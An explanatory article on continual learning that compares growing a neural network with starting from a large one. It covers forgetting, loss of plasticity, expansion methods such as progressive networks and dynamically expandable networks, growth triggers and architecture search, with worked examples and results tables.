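# Growing a Network or Starting with a Large One: How Neural Networks Take In New Concepts in Continual Learning

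## What has to happen inside a network when it meets a new concept?

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in sequence and changes over time, with little or no access to the earlier data. Engineers instead train most neural networks once, on a large shuffled dataset, and hold them fixed while people use them. When enough new data has accumulated, they commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, note that each retraining of a large language model may cost millions of dollars. Retraining is impossible if the developers have deleted the original data or lost the right to use it, or if the learner is a robot that cannot store it all, as Lesort, Lomonaco and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continual Learning for Robotics*.

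A network that keeps learning needs capacity for concepts its earlier data did not contain. Researchers have tried both adding parts to the network as new data arrives and starting with a network far larger than its first tasks require, relying on its spare capacity. Choosing between these approaches requires some understanding of what goes wrong inside a network when it learns something new.

### Units, weights and gradient descent

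A neural network is a mathematical function made of many parts called units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Capacity is how much a network of a given size can represent, whether or not training achieves it.

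Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it: $w' = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. It repeats this for each batch, using only the data in that batch.

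Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two units, one that outputs 1 for an animal with four legs and one that outputs 1 for an animal with horns. The network computes a score for "pet" as a weighted sum of the two. It first trains only on dogs, which have four legs, no horns and a correct score of 1, and it settles on the weights (1, 0). It then trains on goats, which have four legs, horns and a correct score of 0. At first, it scores them 1. Both units are active for goats, so one gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error subtracts 0.5 from both weights, leaving (0.5, −0.5). Goats now correctly score 0, but the score for dogs has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have scored both animals correctly, so the network had the capacity for both concepts, but training on goats alone did not find those weights.

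### What counts as new

A new concept can be a new class, such as cows for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. It can be a new domain, where the job is the same but the inputs look different, as when a driving model from a dry region meets snow. It can be a new fact, such as who won an election held after a language model's training text ends. It can also be a changed rule that reverses the correct answer for the same input. For example, a model that fills in tax forms may have learned that a certain income is exempt, but that income becomes taxable when the legislature lowers the threshold.

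*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) adopts two definitions that make these differences exact. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over it. A task is a set of labels together with a function from inputs to labels. Snow changes the input distribution, and cows add to the set of labels. The election result gives the function a value where the earlier data had none, while the tax law changes an existing value. No network of any size can give both the old and the new tax answer to the same input. Unless the input includes something that distinguishes the cases, such as the date, the network should forget the old answer.

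### Three settings

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the model receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task it is doing. In domain-incremental learning, the model is not told the task and does not need to know it, because the possible answers stay the same while the inputs change. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes it has learned so far. A model that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must then tell a cat from a cow, although the two never appeared together in training.

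Their test on handwritten digits shows how much the setting matters. They split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on one pair after another. For comparison, they trained an identical network on all the pairs at once for the same number of steps.

| Setting | What the model must answer | Accuracy, pairs in sequence | Accuracy, all data at once |
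|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of this known pair? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

In the class-incremental setting, a network that recognised only the last pair would score 20%, so almost no knowledge of the first four pairs remained.

Task labels also make it possible to train a separate network for each task and use the label to pick the right one. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias did this with a small network for each pair, keeping the total number of parameters the same, and reached 99.6% with no forgetting. Without labels, a method has to choose the right part of the network from the input alone. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in their review chapter *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that this choice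 is itself a class-incremental problem. Any method that gives each concept its own parts of the network has this problem.

### Too small, overwritten, or no longer able to learn

A network can fail on a new concept because it is too small. Without its horn unit, the toy network can't distinguish dogs from goats, so no weight on the leg unit gives both the right score. The direct fix is to add a unit that responds to horns.

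Language models can run out of capacity in much the same way. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that such models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most roughly 3 megabytes for a model of 6 million parameters. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), or 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with a model that had received only 20 per parameter. Then they trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text of the earlier kind. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. Most of their experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they are better evidence that a model can fill up than of when a much larger one would.

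The goats illustrate a different failure, overwriting. When the loss on old data rises sharply because of later training, researchers speak of catastrophic forgetting. In the 1980s some expected the damage to be mild, on the reasoning that many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older knowledge. Experiments from 1989 onwards showed otherwise. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, write the damage from one step on a new task as

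$$L_1(w') - L_1(w) = -\eta\, \nabla L_1(\tilde w) \cdot \nabla L_2(w),$$

where $L_1$ is the loss on the old task, $L_2$ the loss on the new one, and $\tilde w$ some point along the step from $w$ to $w'$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step helps the old task as well. If they are at right angles it leaves the old task alone, and if they oppose each other it does harm. In language models, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) find the same quantity at work between single tokens and describe two patterns in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*: "collision", in which a few strongly opposed updates wreck a prediction, and "erosion", in which many weak conflicts add up.

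A network's size alone does not determine how much it overwrites. Mirzadeh and colleagues prove this with two kinds of model that can represent the same functions, a plain linear model and a linear network with one extra layer. They construct a pair of tasks on which the plain model forgets nothing and the layered one can forget. In the toy case, extra capacity helps only partly. Adding a unit that is active only for goats spreads the correction over three weights instead of two, so the output for dogs falls to 0.67 instead of 0.5. To keep the output for dogs unchanged, training must also freeze the weight on legs, and then the original horn unit is enough without the added one.

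The third failure is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new as training continues. If the horn unit comes to output zero for every animal, the gradient for its weight is also zero, and training on more goats won't change it. The unit still adds to the network's size, but gradient descent cannot train it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) contrasts forgetting, which "erases old knowledge", with loss of plasticity, which "prevents the acquisition of new knowledge". New units can help for a while, but they may stop responding too. Dohare and colleagues kept networks learning without adding units by resetting a few little-used ones as training went on.

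In practice the three failures are hard to separate. Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, define an "effective" capacity that depends on the network, the data and the training procedure together. They show that it shrinks as new tasks differ from earlier ones, whatever the architecture. Effective capacity measures what training achieves, so it can fall while the network's size stays the same.

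The three do not account for everything that separates continual training from ordinary training. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image collections into four random chunks and trained a network on them in turn. They saved a copy of the network after each chunk and let a final classifier use all four copies, which rules out forgetting. A network that trained at each stage on all the data so far still did better. They attribute this to some useful features emerging only when the data appear together. They do not claim that the effect is as large as catastrophic forgetting, and they tested only moderate-sized image models. But a growing network that freezes each part after use closely resembles their four saved copies, so it probably has the same disadvantage.

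### Measuring what went wrong

Three measures recur in this field. Write $a_{t,i}$ for the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, with $T$ tasks in all. Mirzadeh and colleagues define them as follows:

- Average accuracy, the mean over all tasks at the end: $A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{T,i}$
- Average forgetting, the mean drop from each earlier task's best accuracy to its final one: $F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \max_{t<T}\,(a_{t,i} - a_{T,i})$
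- Learning accuracy, the mean accuracy on each task just after training on it: $LA_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i,i}$

Here are invented results, in per cent, for two networks on the same three tasks.

| | A: task 1 | A: task 2 | A: task 3 | B: task 1 | B: task 2 | B: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | – | – | 95 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 70 | 94 | – | 94 | 70 | – |
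| After task 3 | 50 | 73 | 90 | 94 | 69 | 50 |

Average accuracy alone doesn't distinguish Network A from Network B, since (50 + 73 + 90)/3 and (94 + 69 + 50)/3 both equal 71. Network A learns well but overwrites what it learned earlier, so its learning accuracy is (95 + 94 + 90)/3 = 93 and its forgetting is ((95 − 50) + (94 − 73))/2 = 33. Network B's forgetting is only ((95 − 94) + (70 − 69))/2 = 1, but it learns less each time, and its learning accuracy is (95 + 70 + 50)/3, or about 72.

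The three numbers are not enough to explain why B learns badly, but two further tests can help. The first is to train the same network on all three tasks at once. If it still does poorly, it may be too small or the tasks may be hard. The second is to train a fresh copy on task 3 alone. If the copy reaches 90 where B stopped at 50, the cause is B's training history or a method that limits changes to the old weights too much.

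### The two approaches

The argument for growing a network is that it can learn new material in new parts and leave the old ones alone. Some methods add a part for every task, others only when the existing network runs short, and many freeze the older parts. *SoftModel* (2026) adds capacity where learning stalls. The new parts contribute nothing at first, so adding them does not change the network's outputs. But the design freezes nothing, so later training can still change the old weights. Using one model per task prevents forgetting, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, count it among the strategies that shift the difficulty into ever-growing storage, model capacity or computation.

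A large fixed network is simple because it needs no rule for when to grow, and every concept can draw on the same features. There is also evidence that wider networks forget less, even without special protection. But a large network requires the memory and computation for its full size from the start, and its spare capacity is finite. Gradient descent may also change the weights that old concepts depend on instead of using the spare capacity for the new one.

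Either approach can borrow from two older families of methods. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into later training. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights, or outputs, that matter to earlier tasks. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tested both on the ten digits in the class-incremental setting. Replay with 100 stored images per digit raised accuracy from 19.9% to 88.8%, while elastic weight consolidation, a well-known penalty on weight changes, reached 20.6%. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a penalty can preserve the boundaries between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, but gives the network no way to compare a 1 with a 2.

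## How does a network grow to take in a new concept?

The network that learned dogs and then goats needed a unit that responds to horns. Adding units, layers or modules during training is called dynamic expansion. The designer of a growing network has to choose when to add parts, which old weights to freeze (hold constant in later training), what values to start the new weights from, and how to connect the new parts to the old ones.

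The idea of growing a network is older than deep learning. Cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1990, adds units during training and freezes the old ones. Meinert and colleagues treat such constructive networks as an early precedent for learned growth. But these networks grow to the right size for one fixed problem, whereas a continual learner may have to change its size repeatedly.

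### Widening a layer without changing its output

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widens a layer by copying units that are already trained, so that engineers don't have to train every larger version of a model from scratch. Suppose a unit outputs 4 and has an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 12 to the next layer. The copy has the same incoming weights, so it also outputs 4. If the outgoing weight of each is then set to 1.5, together they contribute 6 + 6 = 12, and the network's output doesn't change.

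To widen layer $i$ from $n$ to $q$ units, let $g(j)$ be the old unit that unit $j$ copies. The first $n$ units copy themselves and the rest copy old units at random. With $W$ for the old weights and $U$ for the new ones,

$$U^{(i)}_{k,j} = W^{(i)}_{k,g(j)}, \qquad U^{(i+1)}_{j,h} = \frac{1}{|\{x : g(x)=g(j)\}|}\, W^{(i+1)}_{g(j),h}.$$

When Chen and colleagues widen a network by copying a unit, they divide each outgoing weight by the number of units that now share the job. Exact copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they add a little noise unless training is already random enough to separate the copies. To deepen a network, they insert a layer whose weights form the identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged. This works for units that turn negative sums into zero, because doing that twice gives the same result as doing it once. It fails for the older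 sigmoid and tanh functions, as *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes.

In this method, the experimenter decides when the network grows, and no weights are frozen. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network grown from one with about 30% of the weights in most layers reached the same accuracy as a full-size network trained from scratch, but sooner. Chen and colleagues mention lifelong learning as a use, but their networks trained on the same data before and after growing, so the experiments could not show forgetting.

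### A new column for every task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, ruled out overwriting altogether. They start with an ordinary network, which they call a column, and train it on the first task. When a second task arrives, they freeze the column and add another with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below in its own column and, through lateral connections, from the layer below in every older column. Layer $i$ of column $k$ computes

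$$h_i^{(k)} = f\Big(\sum_{j<k} U^{(k:j)} h_{i-1}^{(j)} + W^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $W$ holds the column's own weights into layer $i$, $U$ the lateral ones, and $f$ turns negative sums into zero. No old column receives anything from a newer one and its weights never change, so its outputs for old tasks can't change either. The price is that someone has to announce each new task during training, and at test time the user has to know the task in order to read the right column.

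Rusu and colleagues tested the design on video games. They scored each network by how fast it learned a new game, with 100% set as the score of a single network trained only on that game. On Atari games, four columns averaged 141%, while a single network trained on another game and then fully retrained on the new one averaged 133%. Two columns averaged 132%, but only 96% if the first column held random weights instead of trained ones, so most of the benefit came from what the old column had learned.

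Old features could also do harm. Transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that ready-made features can quickly lead training to a poor solution. They also found that much of the added capacity went unused. With each extra column, the network relied on a smaller share of the old features and depended less on the new column's features. They proposed pruning or adding less capacity each time.

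### Adding only as many units as the task needs

*Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks* (Yoon, Yang and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) presents a method that adds more or less to the network depending on the task. The method goes through up to three stages for each new task.

1. Selective retraining. The first task trains under a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For a new task, the method fits a sparse set of connections from the top hidden layer to the new output, then follows the non-zero connections downwards to find every unit that feeds it. It retrains only those units.
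2. Expansion. If the loss on the new task is still above a threshold $\tau$, the method adds $k$ units to every layer and trains only the new weights, under a penalty $\gamma \sum_g \lVert W_g \rVert_2$, where each group $g$ is the set of incoming weights of one new unit. This kind of penalty can push a whole group to exactly zero, and the method deletes the units for which that happens.
3. Splitting. The method then trains with a penalty on moving away from the old weights and measures how far each unit's incoming weights have drifted, $\rho_i = \lVert w_i^{t} - w_i^{t-1} \rVert_2$. If a unit has drifted further than a second threshold $\sigma$, the method duplicates it and trains again.

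Splitting deals with units whose meaning changes. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects a zebra's stripes and then has to learn about striped T-shirts or fences. Once the unit is split into two copies, each can fit its own task. The method also records which task each new unit was added for, and an old task uses only the units that existed when the network learned it, so the method again needs the task label at test time. Unlike a progressive network, this one leaves old units partly free to change, so later training can improve or damage performance on an old task.

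On three image datasets, the grown network performed about as well as a separate network for every task, using 18.0%, 60.3% and 11.9% of their combined weights. The spread suggests that the method adjusted the network's size to the data. Later methods tried to grow networks more efficiently. Hung, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning*, prune the network after a task, pick out old weights that help with the next one, and expand the network only if that is not enough. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *GROWN*, learn which additions to keep during training, which removes the separate pruning stage. Other researchers replace such rules with a search over candidate structures.

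### A new feature extractor for each group of classes

The designs of Rusu and of Yoon need task labels at test time, so neither suits the class-incremental setting. Yan, Xie and He (2021) built a growing network for that setting in *DER*. Their network has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns that list into a score for every class. When a new group of classes arrives, they freeze the old extractor and add a new one that starts as a copy of the last one. They join the extractors' outputs into one longer list, and a single classifier takes the whole list as input, so the network doesn't need a task label to choose an extractor.

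They also freeze the running averages that the old extractors use to rescale their signals. Otherwise, new images would shift those averages and change the old features even though the weights stayed the same.

The new extractor trains on the new classes together with a small store of old images, 2,000 in one standard test. A second, temporary classifier uses only the new extractor's features and learns to distinguish the new classes from each other and from a single category that holds all the old ones. This pushes the new extractor to learn features that the old extractors lack. Because the new images far outnumber the stored ones, Yan and colleagues then retrain the main classifier on a balanced sample.

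A full extractor for every group of classes takes a lot of memory. Yan and colleagues therefore give every channel (the output of one image filter) a gate between 0 and 1. Training gradually pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, while a penalty on the share of weights in use closes the less useful ones. The method then deletes the closed channels. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which arrived in ten groups. Averaged over the ten steps, pruning reduced the network from 61.6 million to 4.96 million parameters, while accuracy fell only from 75.36% to 74.64%. The unpruned network averages 5.5 extractors of 11.2 million parameters each because it grows from one extractor to ten.

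So much can be removed partly because the extractors overlap. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the example of tigers among the old classes and zebras among the new, where both extractors learn to detect stripes.

### Adding experts and adapters to a large network

An engineer can add small modules to a network already trained on a large dataset instead of copying the whole network. An adapter is a trainable module placed beside the network's original weights, which stay frozen. Experts are parallel sub-networks within a layer, and a router assigns each expert a weight for each input, often zero for all but a few.

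Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning*, add adapters to a frozen image model only when the inputs look new. Each adapter compresses a layer's input into fewer numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, expands the result again and adds it to the layer's output. They train a descriptor with each adapter. This small network learns to reproduce the adapter's training inputs, so it makes large errors on inputs unlike them. The method records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each descriptor's error during training and scores later inputs by $z = (r - \mu)/\sigma$, where $r$ is the new error.

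A layer gains an adapter only if $z$ is above a threshold for every existing descriptor. Suppose the threshold is 1. One descriptor had a mean error of 2 with a deviation of 0.5, and now has an error of 3, so $z = 2$. Another had a mean of 4 with a deviation of 1, and now has an error of 4.5, so $z = 0.5$. Because the second value is below the threshold, the layer reuses its existing adapters. In a sequence of five varied image tasks, with growth allowed only in the last layer, the method added adapters for the first three tasks and none for the last two. Allowing growth throughout the sequence, instead of stopping after the first task, raised final accuracy on that collection from 83.66% to 89.64%.

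The router needs new weights for each new adapter, and it can itself cause forgetting. *MoB* (2025) explains that an expert's knowledge of task 1 may be intact, but if training on task 2 has changed the router, inputs from task 1 no longer reach that expert. Wang and colleagues freeze the router weights that belong to old adapters and train only the new ones. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) instead adds a loss term that keeps the routing aligned with statistics from earlier tasks. In *PERA* (2026), a method for controlling whole-body robots, a new expert starts as a copy of an existing one and competes with eight others for two places. Its score includes a bias fixed before training, and if it ties with an old expert, the old one keeps its place.

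### Growth-induced forgetting

A network can lose old knowledge when it grows, before it has trained on anything new. Suppose the network scores animals correctly as pets with weights of 1 on legs and −1 on horns. An engineer adds a unit that responds to tails and gives it a random outgoing weight of 0.3. Every dog with a tail now scores 1.3 instead of 1, and every goat 0.3 instead of 0. Zhao, Saxena and colleagues (2024) named this problem growth-induced forgetting in *Overcoming Growth-Induced Forgetting in Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, which comes from later data, it comes from the change in structure. It arises when old inputs pass through the whole enlarged network, as they normally do without task labels. A progressive network with task labels avoids it because its old columns never receive input from new units.

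Zhao and colleagues compared ways of growing an image network that learned four versions of a digit dataset in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently.

| How the network grew | Average accuracy at the end | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 66.6% | 11.17 |
| Wider layers | 67.9% | 11.31 |
| New modules connected sideways | 42.4% | 22.16 |
| Extra layers | 37.3% | 19.93 |

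Extra layers alter everything that passes through them, so their poor result is plausible. But widening added only about 1% more parameters, while the other methods nearly doubled the network's size, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the kind of growth from the effect of the amount. It also reports accuracy after all the training, which mixes forgetting caused by growth with ordinary overwriting. The experiments used a single random seed. A cleaner test would measure accuracy on old data immediately before and after adding the new parts.

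By that test, copying units as Chen and colleagues do causes almost no forgetting, and none without the added noise. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, get the same result with new units whose incoming weights are random and whose outgoing weights are zero. The tail unit would then add nothing to any score at first. The incoming weights can't also start at zero, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, and the gradient for an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing one. If both were zero, the unit would never learn. When only the outgoing weights are zero, they change first and the incoming weights follow. Zhao and colleagues reject setting all the new weights to zero for this reason. They instead add random weights near the end of training on one dataset and fit them to that dataset before the next one arrives, while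 freezing the important old weights.

Freezing a network's old parts doesn't guarantee that they keep their influence on old inputs. Wang and colleagues' router converts its scores into weights that add up to 1, so two adapters with equal scores each get a weight of 1/2. A third with the same score reduces both weights to 1/3, even though no old parameter has changed. The old adapters keep their influence only if the router learns to give the new adapter a low score on old inputs.

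Adding units without changing the network's output also doesn't protect earlier knowledge during later training. When training on goats changes the tail unit's outgoing weight, the scores of dogs with tails change too. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore combine growth with elastic weight consolidation, but don't apply its penalty to the new weights. When they removed the units grown for one task from a trained network, accuracy on earlier tasks hardly changed, so the added units had interfered little with older knowledge.

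### Deciding when to grow

Rusu and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues, add parts whenever a new task or group of classes arrives. This is simple, but it needs a clear boundary between tasks and adds capacity even when the old network could have handled the new task. Kim (2025), in *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, instead adds experts on a fixed schedule. When Kim's game-playing agent entered a new part of its world, the router shifted most of its weight to the newer expert, although nobody had labelled the change. However, a fixed schedule adds experts whether or not the network is short of room.

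Yoon and colleagues grow the network when its loss remains too high. *LACE* (2026) uses a similar signal continuously, adding one unit at a time with small random weights, up to a set maximum and with a pause after each addition. But as Raghunathan and colleagues point out in criticizing earlier growth rules, a loss can stay high for reasons other than the network's size, such as a poor learning rate or units that have stopped responding. The loss can also be low when the network is short of room. One training step on goats brought their loss to zero by halving the score for dogs. A trigger based only on the loss on new data would miss this, so it can detect a shortage of room only if something also stops the network from overwriting its old weights. *LACE* trains old and new weights together, so it is open to this error.

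Raghunathan and colleagues look inside the network and require two signs of saturation before a layer grows. One is the share of the layer's units that produce independent patterns over a batch of $n$ inputs. They collect the activations of a layer with $M$ units in a matrix $H$ and count its singular values above a small threshold $\varepsilon$ (roughly, the number of distinct directions in which the activations vary):

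$$\varphi = \frac{1}{M}\,\big|\{\sigma_i(H/\sqrt{n}) > \varepsilon\}\big|.$$

This sign is present when $\varphi > \gamma\varphi_0$, where $\varphi_0$ is the value at the end of the previous task and $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. The other sign is present when the Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the network's predictions depend on each weight, exceeds a running average from past tasks for most of the layer's weights. Because the old data is gone, the method computes the Fisher information on the current task, so it is only indirect evidence that the weights matter to earlier tasks.

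If both signs are present, the layer gains $M(\varphi - \gamma\varphi_0)$ units. For example, a layer with $M = 40$ units, $\varphi_0 = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.86$ gains 40 × (0.86 − 0.81) = 2 units.

In their tests, the double trigger gave accuracy at least 1.9 percentage points higher than growth by loss, by schedule or by a fixed amount per task. Using only the first sign made the networks much larger and slightly less accurate. The rule also added units in sensible places. When each task scrambled the pixels of digit images differently, the first layer grew from about 32 to 60 units and the second stayed the same size. When the tasks were different pairs of ordinary digits, the second layer grew more. The networks had two hidden layers and fewer than 50,000 weights, and Raghunathan and colleagues have not extended the rule to the architectures used in large image and language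 models.

A good trigger for adding units keeps the network smaller only if tasks overlap. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each task is to memorise an unrelated random pattern. In this case, their own rule adds about $1-\gamma$ units per task, so the layer keeps growing in proportion to the number of tasks.

Another option is to add a network first and decide afterwards whether to keep it. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026) trains a provisional network on the new classes, then tests whether the features of an existing one are saturated. If they are, the method keeps both networks. If not, it compresses them into one. Each compression slightly damages old knowledge, so the method then lowers its threshold for keeping the next addition. Deciding after training gives the method more evidence than predicting beforehand would, but it has to train every addition in full,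 including those it discards.

### A growing network as a masked wide one

A progressive network ends up as wide as a large fixed network, but with fewer connections. Suppose every column has $n$ units per layer. Between two hidden layers, column $k$ has $n^2$ weights of its own and $n^2$ lateral weights from each of the $k-1$ older columns, or $kn^2$ in all. After $T$ tasks the total is

$$n^2(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{n^2\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

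A dense network of the same final width has $nT$ units per layer and $(nT)^2$ weights between them. For $n = 100$ and $T = 10$, the progressive network has 550,000 weights and the dense one has 1,000,000. Ten separate networks with no lateral connections would have only 100,000, so the lateral connections make a progressive network grow with the square of the number of tasks. Rusu and colleagues compress the old features before passing them on, which saves weights in image-filter layers. It saves none in an ordinary layer, because the matrix that compresses $k-1$ columns to $n$ numbers has $(k-1)n^2$ weights, as many as the lateral connections would have without compression.

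The 450,000 missing weights are the ones that would carry signals from newer columns to older ones. Written as one wide layer, a progressive network with three columns computes

$$\begin{bmatrix} h_i^{(1)} \\ h_i^{(2)} \\ h_i^{(3)} \end{bmatrix} = f\left( \begin{bmatrix} W^{(1)} & 0 & 0 \\ U^{(2:1)} & W^{(2)} & 0 \\ U^{(3:1)} & U^{(3:2)} & W^{(3)} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} h_{i-1}^{(1)} \\ h_{i-1}^{(2)} \\ h_{i-1}^{(3)} \end{bmatrix} \right).$$

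An engineer could build the full-width network at the start, multiply its weights by a mask that holds the upper-right blocks at zero, and update only row $k$ of the blocks during task $k$. With the same starting values and the same data in the same order, this fixed network would learn exactly the same weights as the progressive one. The rows for future tasks would stay at their random starting values and affect nothing, because the mask cuts them off from the older columns. *Prefix-LM* (2026) uses the same triangular pattern to keep a narrow part of a wide model usable on its own. That part stays unchanged only if the rest of the model sends nothing back to it.

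The other designs can be described the same way. Yan and colleagues' extractors together form a wide network whose weight matrices are non-zero only in the diagonal blocks, and the classifier then combines their outputs. *LACE* explicitly uses a mask to switch on each new unit. Chen and colleagues' widened network has no mask after it grows, so it differs from an ordinary wide network only in its starting weights.

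These designs therefore differ from ordinary training of a large network mostly in which connections exist and when each weight may change. Ordinary training updates all 1,000,000 weights on every task, including those that feed new features into old units. Through those connections, new data can improve old skills but can also damage them. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that networks with frozen parts share features in only one direction, since old tasks cannot benefit from later learning.

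The designer of the fixed network has to guess $n$ and $T$ in advance. If there are more tasks than guessed, the network has no unused rows left for them. *MILE* (2026) describes this as the limit of giving each task its own weights inside a fixed network. The progressive network has only 10,000 weights between two layers during the first task, and its designer can choose the size of each column when the task arrives.

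## Can an architecture search decide where to add capacity?

Growth rules contain numbers chosen by hand, such as the loss threshold above which Yoon and colleagues' network expands. An architecture search chooses the structure automatically, by comparing candidates or optimising over them. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) describes any such search by the structures it may consider, how it explores them, and how it estimates a candidate's quality without training it fully. In continual learning, the candidates are usually different ways of extending the existing network.

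### A controller that proposes how many units to add

If a network has two hidden layers and each can gain 0 to 29 units for a new task, there are 30 × 30 = 900 options, and finding the best would require training every one. *Reinforced Continual Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2018) trains a second network, the controller, to propose promising candidates. The controller is recurrent, meaning it works in steps and feeds the result of each step into the next. At each step it outputs a probability for every number of units that one layer could gain, and the method draws a number at random according to those probabilities.

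The method then adds the units, trains only their weights on the new task, and measures the accuracy $A_t$ on held-out data. The controller's reward is

$$R_t = A_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i,$$

where $k_i$ is the number of units added to layer $i$ and $m$ is the number of layers. (Xu and Zhu print a plus sign before $\alpha$, but they find that a larger $\alpha$ gives smaller networks, which requires a minus.) For digit images with scrambled pixels they set $\alpha = 0.0003$, so ten extra units are worth adding only if they raise accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

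The number of units is a whole number, so the reward has no gradient with respect to it, and ordinary gradient descent can't improve the controller directly. Instead, a third network predicts the reward $R_t$, and the method changes the controller's weights in proportion to $(R_t - V)\,\nabla \log \pi$, where $V$ is the predicted reward and $\pi$ is the probability the controller gave the proposal. Proposals that do better than predicted become more likely. After a fixed number of trials, the method keeps the candidate with the highest reward.

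Xu and Zhu tested this on three streams of ten tasks each. On CIFAR-100, with ten new classes per task, their final network had 42% fewer parameters than a progressive network and 53% fewer than Yoon and colleagues' network, and it was more accurate than either. Fixed networks were much less accurate, but they were also smaller, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from growing and how much from size. Xu and Zhu's network freezes its old weights, as a progressive network does, so it forgets nothing but needs task labels at test time.

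The search made training much slower:

| Method | Ten scrambled-digit tasks (seconds) | CIFAR-100 in ten tasks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed network, no protection | 173 | 149 |
| Fixed network with elastic weight consolidation | 1,319 | 508 |
| Progressive network | 452 | 167 |
| Yoon and colleagues' expandable network | 21,686 | 1,428 |
| Reinforced Continual Learning | 34,583 | 3,936 |

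On the digits, the search took almost ten hours, 77 times as long as the progressive network. Yoon and colleagues' method was also slow, although it has no controller.

Later methods vary widely in search time. *Efficient Architecture Search for Continual Learning* (2020) uses a controller that makes a decision for each unit. The controller can also enlarge a layer's image filters if it chooses this for most of the units, since all filters in a layer must be the same size. Gambella and colleagues list its search time as about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), compared with about 93 hours for Continual NAS, another reinforcement-learning search, which also retrains on all past data. The benchmarks and hardware differ, so the comparison is only rough.

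### Reuse, adapt or add a layer

In *Learn to Grow*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019) search over whole layers instead of numbers of units. Their method stores every version of each layer that earlier tasks produced. For a new task, a layer can reuse any stored version, adapt one by placing an adapter beside it, or start a new version from random weights. With $n$ stored versions, the layer has $2n + 1$ options. Even for the second task, when $n = 1$, a network with 25 layers has $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, possible structures.

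Li and colleagues avoid training these one by one. They borrow a technique from DARTS, a general architecture search, and build a single network that computes all the options and mixes their outputs. If $g_c$ is option $c$ and $s_c$ is its score, the layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = \sum_c \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}\; g_c(x_l).$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give three options shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores can take any value, so gradient descent can adjust them. The method alternates between training the weights on one part of the new task's data and training the scores on another part. A penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, discourages options that need many new parameters. Each layer then keeps only its highest-scoring option, and the method trains the resulting network on the task.

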